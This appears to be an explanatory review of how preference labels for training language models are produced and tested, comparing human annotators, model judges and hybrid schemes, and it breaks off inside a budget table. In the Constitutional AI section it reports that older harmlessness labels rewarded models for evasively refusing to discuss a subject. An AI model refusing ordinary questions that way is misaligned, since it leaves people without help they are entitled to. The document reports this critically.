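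A factual sentence has a correct rating, so deference to a wrong verdict shows up as an error. Deference is harder to detect on subjective questions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators mark themes such as vaccine hesitancy in quotations from community meetings. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a model, and others did not.

The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, annotators averaged 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly toward the model's. They failed about as many basic comprehension checks as those without them, so an ordinary test for carelessness would not have detected this shift.

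When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the models, the scores rose. The same effect would undermine statistical corrections that treat human labels as the truth. In the earlier example, the developer lowered a judge's pass rate from 80% to 72% because the judge was 8 points more lenient than people on a sample. If people see the judge's verdict first and adopt it in half the cases where they would have disagreed, the gap shrinks to 4 points. The developer then reports 76% instead of 72%, and the figure still appears to have been corrected with human labels.

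Financial incentives may not make annotators more accurate. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked a model's labels on tables of emissions data, and a bonus for the best performers did not improve accuracy. This result contrasts with the theory of performance pay, in which annotators take more care when they expect to earn more by doing so. The accuracy of the model's first three labels had almost no effect on how people treated the next seven, so they apparently did not adjust their trust to the model's record. People with less favorable attitudes toward AI were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the model's errors.

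*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes another option, in which annotators criticize a model's description of a video and the model uses their comments to write the final version. The comments have to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix it. The model does most of the writing, and annotators can record ideas that they couldn't express by choosing between two responses.

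### What a fast choice can mean

The time an annotator takes to choose between two responses might show how strong the preference was, which a preference label does not record. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theory from psychology called the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person accumulates evidence for one response or the other, with random fluctuations, and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. The total usually reaches the threshold sooner when the person likes one response much better than when the two are close.

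Let r be the strength of someone's preference for response A. With the threshold set to 1, the model gives

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is close to r when r is small and levels off at 1 when r is large. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2r. The second gives these times, in arbitrary units:

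| Strength of preference (r) | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As r goes from 2 to 4, the choices barely change, but the decision time halves. A developer would need many labels to distinguish these two preferences from choices alone, and far fewer if it also recorded times. Together, the two formulas give an estimate of r, which is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, divided by the average time. Sawarni and colleagues used this relationship in a training method that tolerates errors in the estimated times, and showed that it learns strong preferences from much less data.

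Response times could also help distinguish a slight preference that everyone shares from firm preferences that divide people, which more labels from new annotators cannot do. In the model, people with a slight preference (r = 0.5) take almost four times as long as people with a firm one (r = 4 or −4). *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a way to estimate the average preference of a divided group without knowing who gave which label. According to the paper, standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

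The theory is hard to apply to chatbot responses because people have to read them first. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on simulated and partly simulated data and on preferences between images, which people can take in at a glance. An annotator may spend a minute reading the painkiller answers and two seconds deciding. Another may click after two seconds without reading either answer, and the method would record a very strong preference.

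Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such problems in *ResponseRank* by comparing decision times only within one annotator's work and using only their order. Faster choices count as stronger preferences, and the reward model learns to give them larger score gaps. In simulations, this method needed 61–83% as much data as the standard one to reach the same accuracy.

On MultiPref, the dataset labeled by crowdworkers and experts, response times were not a useful guide to preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the task obscured the signal, because annotators also had to rate specific qualities and justify their choices. Using annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised a benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators who labeled each pair raised it by 3.0 points, but this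 requires several people to label the same pair, while response times cost almost nothing to record.

### Fatigue and inattention

Researchers can also use timing records to look for tired annotators. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who classified 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, with labels such as positive, negative and neutral. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. All three students were native speakers and had trained together.

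The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. The trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because random ordering alone would produce runs of about 1.6, given the final shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for much of the increase.

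Speed did not explain the decline in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had leveled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on, so here too time was a poor indicator of how clear a case was.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. The later batches, which ran into exam season, had the longest gaps. The students' standards may have drifted over several weeks. But students who labeled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together, and could have talked even if they didn't see each other's labels. In that case, some of the early agreement was not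 independent, and label quality may have declined less than it appears.

Developers can reduce some of these problems by changing the task. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages annotators to rely on superficial features, and that a forced choice hides uncertainty. They recommend an "unsure" option, with no penalty for using it. If many annotators choose it for the same pair, the instructions may need work.

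Nobody supervises chatbot users who pick between two answers, and a company cannot easily ask them to repeat a comparison. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from different models, one known to be better. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random, and the company can discard that person's labels. In most of their tests, this filter improved the trained model. When the two answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike, and filtering did not help.

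The users in these tests were simulated. A reward model made the attentive choices, and a coin toss made the careless ones. Real users can prefer the weaker model for good reasons, for example because its answers are shorter or less alarming. A user who did so half the time would look exactly like one who was not paying attention, and the company would discard their labels too.

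## Experiments that replace human labels with model labels

To test directly whether labeling is labor rather than judgment, researchers train one copy of a model on human labels and another on model labels, then compare the two. They have run versions of this experiment since 2022, and the copy trained on model labels has usually done about as well. That result is hard to interpret, because models can also improve when nobody has compared the responses at all.

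### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic had many labels from crowdworkers on which of two responses was less harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with 16 written principles and a model that applied them. Under one principle, the model chose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The researchers began with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, so it might well help someone break into a neighbor's wifi. They then took three steps:

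1. The assistant answered about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. It criticized each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times in all. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model wrote two responses to each prompt. Another model received both, along with one of the principles, and gave a probability that each was the better one. These probabilities served as labels.
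3. The researchers mixed the 182,831 model labels on harmlessness with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

People therefore still supplied more than 40% of the labels, and the experiment tested only whether a model could replace them in judging harmlessness. Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation and found the new model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

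But the two models had learned from different instructions. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked for the more harmless response, and a refusal to discuss the subject often won. By the final comparison, Anthropic considered such evasion a fault and told crowdworkers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. The model trained on the old labels then lost points for behavior that those labels had rewarded, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the new model's advantage therefore came from a change in Anthropic's judgment, and that part is little evidence about who should do the labeling.

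The episode also shows why written principles appeal to developers. A company that changes its mind can edit a sentence instead of collecting new human labels. When Bai and colleagues trained a model too much, it reacted harshly to some prompts and told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A person had to notice the fault, but the team could then rewrite some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the responses.

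Principles this short leave much unspecified. Coyne observes that one as vague as "avoid harmfulness" may encode hardly any of the designers' own preferences. The labeling model then has to rely on whatever it learned in its own training.

### Human and model labels on the same pairs

*Beyond human data*, an early Interconnects commentary on Constitutional AI, called for a direct comparison of reward models trained on human labels with those trained on model labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, releasing their first results in 2023.

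The researchers used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and more than 40,000 pairs each from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, all of which people had already labeled. PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's leading models, labeled the pairs again. It labeled each pair twice, once in each order, because models tend to favor a response for its position. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. Three human raters then judged each set of responses.

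| Human raters' verdict | Trained on model labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Dialogue responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

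The starting model's responses were harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters preferred responses from the model trained on model labels to those from the model trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Lee and colleagues estimate that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

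Training on either kind of label made the model's summaries longer, about 160 characters instead of 132. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the gain over the starting model, so a good part of what the two sets of labels had in common may have been a preference for longer text.

The harmlessness result favors model labels over human ones, but the measure ignores helpfulness, so a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 100%. The human labels were also poor. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators for this dataset often chose one response when the principles agreed that the other was better. If many of those choices were careless, PaLM 2 may have won by doing the labor more carefully.

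With the best instructions, PaLM 2 Large matched annotators on only 78% of summaries where the annotator had been confident, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Reward models trained on its labels also predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness). Even so, the finished models were equally popular. Perhaps most of the differences between the labels were random and averaged out in training, or the final comparison was too coarse to detect their effect.

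Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which the smallest PaLM 2 model labeled the summaries, supports the second explanation. This labeler agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the summaries had swapped places. Raters still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 71% for the large labeler. But when the researchers varied the large labeler's instructions, labels that matched people slightly better produced a significantly better model. The comparison apparently detects some differences in label quality and misses others.

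Lee and colleagues also tried training without preference labels. During reinforcement learning, a model scored each response from 1 to 10. In the helpfulness experiment, the scorer was an exact copy of the model being trained, as it was before reinforcement learning began. Raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time, slightly more often than they preferred the models trained with either set of labels. The scoring added no new information about what people want beyond a short instruction to reward helpfulness and honesty, so the training must have made the model apply more reliably what it had already learned. Some of the improvement that developers credit to human labels may come about in the same way.

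### Comparisons since 2025

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and model labels, which leaves out the difference in price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compared human and model-generated data at equal budgets. At $1 per human label, the low end of Lambert's price range, and a cent per model label, $300 buys 300 human labels or 30,000 model labels. Model-generated data achieved high win rates with as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at roughly 100 times the budget, and did not match it on summarization at any budget tested.

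These results reflect the price of labels and do not show that a human label is less useful. If human labels cost 100 times as much as model labels, the two helpfulness datasets would be about the same size at the point where human data caught up, so a label of either kind would be about equally useful, as in the earlier experiment. The practical conclusion is different, because a developer with a small budget gets much more from model labels even if each one is no better.

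Banerjee and colleagues also found that one widely used source of human preference data did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. Model labels could therefore outperform human labels in one study and do worse in another, depending on who supplied the human labels.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five public preference datasets with identical settings. A Llama model's average benchmark score rose from 50.1 to 50.4 with HelpSteer, which people rated, and to 51.4 with UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. But the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. HelpSteer is smaller, and a model judge rated 35% of its prompts average or worse. A separate reward model agreed with the recorded choice on 70–80% of pairs in each dataset, which gives no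 sign that the human labels caused HelpSteer's smaller gain.

The training method can affect whether model labels or the original labels produce the better model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes labeling pairs of responses automatically with a probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations. Four people compared responses from models trained on the probe's labels with responses from models trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dataset. With identity preference optimization, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of the comparisons. With direct preference optimization, it did worse than the model trained on the original labels.

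### Whether the labels or the stronger model did the work

Training a weaker model on a strong model's labels can teach it which responses are better. It can also pass on some of the strong model's general ability, which has little to do with anyone's preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

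Developers of open models often trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, and then trained it further on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this procedure on several base models. The second stage usually raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. They then had GPT-4 write answers to the same prompts and trained the base models to imitate those answers, without preference labels. These models did at least as well as the two-stage models in every case. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage of the usual procedure, further training on its labels added little or nothing.

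The likely reason is that a labeler can only choose between the responses it is given. Each pair contained an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training, and GPT-4 could often have written a better answer than either. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible responses. In the simulation, a student whose responses ranked around the 40th percentile learned more from imitating a teacher around the 80th percentile than from accurate labels on its own responses.

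They warn against applying this to human annotators. People often write worse answers than the ones they would choose, so comparing answers is a good use of their time. For a model, writing an answer can take less compute than comparing two, because it has less text to process. The original justification for RLHF, that comparing is easier than writing, therefore applies to people but not necessarily to models. A developer who replaces annotators with a model without changing the task may be asking for the wrong kind of feedback.

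GPT-4 both supplied the labels and scored the finished models. This should have favored the models trained on its labels, which makes their failure to win more striking. But GPT-4 may also favor answers that resemble its own, which would help the models that imitate its answers, and no human raters checked the result.

### Preference data without a judge

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no judge to label answers. They started from the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model with a well-documented training process. In that recipe, large models answer 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the model being trained learns to prefer a higher-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used answers from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always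 marked the larger model's answer as better without comparing the answers.

| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Answers from large models, labels from GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B always preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, labels from GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B always preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |

The Qwen models were no better overall than the model they helped to train, and the two smallest were much worse. A simpler experiment helps explain how weaker models could still improve it. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, the average fell to 1.1. Preference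 training pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, far beyond either of them.

Geng and colleagues also proved a result for a simple classifier. Let s measure how close the student is to a perfect classifier, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and let c and r measure the same for the better and the worse teacher. Preferring the better teacher's answers can improve the student if

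(c − r) × (1 − s²) > s × overlap

where the overlap is large if the errors that separate the better teacher from the worse one are also the student's own errors. Suppose the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at 0.5 and 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so the student can improve as long as the overlap is below 0.09, even though both teachers are worse than it is. In a classifier with very many parameters, unrelated errors hardly overlap.

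Under the theorem, errors that both teachers make equally cancel out, but an error that the better teacher makes more often does not. If larger models tend to give more soothing medical answers than smaller ones, and the student is already too soothing, always preferring the larger model's answers will make the student even more soothing.

The method also needs a clear difference in quality between the two models' answers. Results improved as the gap grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) with the next two sizes down left the student worse than before training. Cai and Li estimate that in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has a 98% chance of beating one with half a billion, but only a 72% chance of beating a Llama model with 8 billion. When both answers come from the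 same model, as they often do in RLHF, knowing which model wrote them does not help predict which answer is better.

### How much judgment ordinary labels hold

GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the larger model is better" on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's changed roughly 50,000 labels but did not improve the average score. Under the retraining test, GPT-4o's careful comparison was therefore labor, and undemanding enough that a rule based on model size could replace it.

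These results don't show that human labels are unnecessary. The labels tested came from GPT-4o, and nobody tested whether nurses' labels on medical answers would have added anything. The benchmarks also mostly cover knowledge, math, code and following explicit instructions, where an answer key or a program can check the answers. The exceptions hint that the choice of labels can matter. The two sets of labels gave different results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges answers to open-ended requests. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, GPT-4o's labels led to a score of 62.4, compared with 57.7 for the size rule.

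A more cautious conclusion is that a label reflects little judgment when one answer is plainly better, and that public preference data contains many such pairs because developers deliberately mix answers from models of different strength. In the painkiller comparison, by contrast, both answers are accurate and well written, and either could have come from a large or small model. Most of the judgment is probably in close pairs like this one, where a rule about model size is least reliable.

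A model's label may still contain someone else's judgment. In *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, models compare two responses on four qualities, and the developers combine the scores with equal weights. By setting the weights, the developers decide every close case in the dataset. They note that medical applications might prioritize correctness.

### Errors that users notice and judges miss

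So far, the evidence suggests that models can take over most ordinary labeling. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) presents the strongest counter-evidence. It examines what users write when a chatbot gets something wrong, and whether a model could have found the problem without their feedback.

Half of the study used planted errors. The researchers took 500 responses to difficult requests, mostly about code and math, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error, producing 2,000 flawed responses. For example, Gemini might reverse a cause and its effect, or delete the condition from a database command so that the command erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint in the style of a hurried user. The other half of the study used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

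A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised each flawed response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision fixed the issue. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the issue and the other did not.

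| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

Feedback helped in every setting, but the judge often didn't choose the improved answer. On the large model's revisions in real conversations, it chose the uncorrected answer almost twice as often as the corrected one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more and content less, and they think the judge favored their more polished style.

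Models also had more trouble judging fixes they could not make without help. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of the small model's revisions in which only one had removed the planted error. It picked the right one 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error alone, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it. This fits the statistical result that a judge no better than the model it evaluates adds limited information.

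In 2025, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi used a reward model to compare responses written with and without users' complaints. The responses written without them scored higher, and the researchers concluded that such feedback is noisy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that result to the evaluation. If they are right, the way some researchers measured human feedback led them to undervalue it.

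Their evidence has different weaknesses in each half. In the planted-error half, the model that wrote the complaints had also inserted the errors, so it had exact information about what was wrong and how to fix it. Real users may notice only that something seems off. Vaguer complaints still helped. One that said only that the answer was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

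The real conversations avoid that problem but are much harder to score. When people checked Gemini's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the issue, their agreement with Gemini (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real conversations. The 34% and 54% figures rely on those verdicts to identify the only answer that fixed the issue. If many of the verdicts are wrong, the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer.

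It is also unclear whether human annotators would have done better. The researchers considered having people compare the revisions, but a small trial showed that the answers were too long and the subjects too varied. A user who has run code and seen it fail knows something that an annotator or a model can't easily see in the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro might also have chosen correctly more often if it had seen the user's complaint during the comparison, so the failure may come more from missing information than from an inability to judge. A model can usually act on a complaint once the user has written it down.

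This kind of feedback counts as judgment under the definition used here because it depends on knowledge that the instructions do not contain, but it has little to do with values. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This removed about half of the feedback. The filter would probably also have removed the frightened woman's wish to be told less, or more. The researchers did not train any models on the feedback, but they expect similar results if someone does.

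### Scoring a model with the judge that trained it

The choice of judge matters most when the same model supplies the training labels and scores the result. Suppose people divide evenly between warning and reassurance on questions like the painkiller one, but a model judge picks the reassuring answer 90% of the time. A model trained on the judge's labels learns to always reassure, while one trained on human labels reassures only half the time and otherwise warns. If the judge then compares the two models, it picks each equally often when both reassure, and picks the first 90% of the time when they differ. The first model therefore wins 70% of the comparisons, although people would put it at 50%. Collecting more labels or running a larger evaluation would not reveal the problem.

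Several studies use a deliberately circular design, in which the same model provides the training labels and evaluates the result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an open model from OpenAI labels the data used to train other judges and also evaluates the models trained with those judges. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a simulator of human feedback makes the choices during training and then calculates the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. This design is a reasonable way to find out which training method learns a known set of preferences fastest. It cannot show whether people share those preferences, so it isn't evidence that human labels are unnecessary.

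Scoring with a different model helps only if it doesn't share the first model's errors, and leading models from different companies share many. Their common tendencies can also favor one group of people. Jha's three model judges, for example, all matched crowdworkers more often than experts. Benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they can't measure how well a response balances warning and reassurance.

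Even a small group of human raters can be a useful independent check on model judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model before and after training. The majority of four model judges preferred the trained version in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. For the majority of human annotators, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. People recorded many more ties, but with ties excluded, the trained version won 83% of the comparisons judged by models and 85% of those judged by people. The model judges exaggerated how often there was a noticeable difference, but they agreed with people about which version was better overall. The annotators were not experts, so their agreement with the judges is weak evidence about errors that only a specialist would notice.

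Before training anything, a developer can also test whether a model could replace a human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a panel of annotators that includes a model agrees about as well as an all-human panel. The paper recommends running the test separately for each task, because passing on one task doesn't mean the model will pass on another. It also notes that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

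## Experiments that divide a labeling job between people and models

A developer can usually split a labeling job by having a model judge label most pairs and paying annotators to label the rest. With a fixed budget, it is hard to pick the pairs that a person should label, because the developer has to pick them before knowing what the person would say. A human label is worth buying if the model's label would have been wrong, or if the human label would improve the reward model's predictions on many other pairs.

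### Predicting where human labels help

Miranda and colleagues built MultiPref, the dataset with separate crowd and expert labels, for this purpose. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), they described each pair by features such as the prompt's complexity, whether it raised safety concerns and how similar the two responses were. They then made many versions of the dataset, each with a different mix of human and model labels. They trained a reward model on each version and scored the model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

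They used these results to fit a formula that predicts the score from the number of human labels on each kind of pair. If mixes with more human labels on safety questions tend to score higher, the formula gives those labels a positive value. A developer can then compare many possible mixes without training a reward model for each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixes scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on human labels alone or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity and on prompts with moderate safety concerns. One possible reason is that simple prompts leave little to decide and very complex ones are hard for annotators too. The painkiller question would probably count as a moderate safety concern.

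A mix beat human labels alone, so replacing some human labels with a model's must have improved the reward model. Under the retraining test, those labels were labor, and the model did it better. The evidence is weaker that human labels involved judgment where they helped, because annotators may have weighed something the model could not, or may just have checked facts more reliably than a 2024 model. The estimated values are also averages for a kind of prompt and depend on RewardBench, which mostly tests whether a reward model recognizes clearly better answers. As Ding, Gao and colleagues point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the experiments covered reward models and picking the best of several responses, but not the final stage of training a language model.

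### Correcting labels that look wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for individual labels that are probably wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers sort the pairs by the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other response.
3. They keep the labels with large positive gaps and reverse those with large negative gaps without asking anyone. People label pairs next to the reversed ones, where the reward model still contradicts GPT-4o but less strongly.
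4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the model labels that look safe. The process then starts again from the new scores.

The sorting works because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many labels. If GPT-4o usually chooses the more accurate summary but picks an inaccurate one in one pair, the reward model may score that summary one point lower than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then gives GPT-4o's label only a 27% probability, even though it was trained on that label.

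Xu and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF, 161,000 pairs) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR, 93,000 pairs). They used human labels for 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second. All of these labels came from a random quarter of each dataset, in which people labeled about one pair in four. The last reward model then relabeled the whole dataset, and they trained a small language model on those labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

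| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs, after editing | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human labels on all pairs, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Targeted labels did better than the same number of random ones, and better than a full set of human labels. But the experiment collected no new human labels. When the method called for one, the researchers took it from an existing dataset that they had already edited, and they treated the edited labels as correct. To edit the dataset, they had trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that it scored as wrong, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

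Xu and colleagues made this change because both datasets contain many annotation errors, and Claude judged the model trained on the edited labels to be better. But a reward model's predictions also contradict labels that are merely unusual. If most annotators chose reassuring medical answers, the edit would reverse the nurse's choices along with the misclicks. The edit also removes labels that a reward model cannot fit, which makes the task easier for a method that uses a reward model to extend a few labels to many pairs. The 6–7% is therefore the effort needed to recover a cleaned-up version of human preferences, and recovering annotators' actual choices might take more.

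A further test shows that the value of a human label depends on the labels around it, since a few correct labels had little effect among many wrong ones. With initial labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful model labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%).

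### Choosing the most informative question

Both of these methods start with a fixed set of pairs. Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* instead creates pairs as it goes and tries to collect only labels that the reward model can learn from. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which can form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached, and each separately estimates the chance that a person would choose one response in a pair over the other. The method requests a label for the pair on which these estimates vary most.

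The estimates vary when the networks disagree, not when they all predict a close call. If half the networks give response A a 90% chance of being chosen and half give it 10%, a person's choice will show which half is nearer the truth. If all 100 networks give it a 50% chance, one more choice teaches the reward model little. So once the reward model has learned that people divide evenly between warning and reassurance, this method stops selecting such pairs, however much judgment each answer would take.

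In one example, the task in the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The networks varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice would show which reading people consider right.

With this method, fewer than 20,000 choices produced a model as good as one trained on 200,000 choices in the ordinary way. Selecting pairs accounts for only part of the gain. The new method also updates the model after every 64 choices, so later choices concern the kind of responses the model currently writes, while the ordinary method collects all its choices on responses from the starting model.

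A simulated annotator made the choices instead of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored each response, and the computer drew a choice at random with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns. The simulated annotator is unaffected by fatigue, and because it has only one scale of values, it cannot represent a public with firm, opposite preferences.

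The researchers also project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion ordinary ones, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's results, which came from at most 200,000 choices, and extrapolated one curve to a million and the other to a billion.

Other experiments found little benefit from selecting pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an earlier method called active preference learning, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and labels from reward models and GPT-5. Selection did not significantly improve win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. But it seemed to protect one model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs.

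The results differ partly because the methods choose different pairs. Active preference learning first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap in the model's own implied scores. The model already predicts the outcome of these pairs with confidence, so a label often just confirms the prediction. Ding and colleagues also tested active preference learning and found that it improved the quality of a set of labels less than random selection did.

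Researchers disagree about which pairs of responses annotators should compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the most informative because they are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favors pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, building on the finding by Geng and colleagues that such differences drive preference training. Each rule may suit its own purpose, since finding the point where people's preferences switch requires near-ties, while training a model to give better responses requires clear contrasts. Under the second rule, however, annotators would spend their time on the pairs where their judgment matters least.

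Some newer work also uses no human labelers. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) steer a model toward responses unlike those in past comparisons. The preferences came from a reward model and, for programming problems, from running the code. On general requests, their final model beat the starting model 92.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a model trained the ordinary way.

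### A budget example

The prices and error rates in this example are invented. A developer has 10,000 pairs to label and $1,100. A human label costs $1 and a model label costs 1 cent, so the developer can label every pair with the model for $100 and buy 1,000 human labels with the rest. The model's confidence is low on 2,000 pairs, and it mislabels 30% of them, or 600. Its confidence is high on the other 8,000, and it mislabels 5% of those, or 400. For simplicity, human labels are always right in this example.

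| How the developer spends $1,100 | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels for all pairs, people check 1,000 at random | 100 | 900 |
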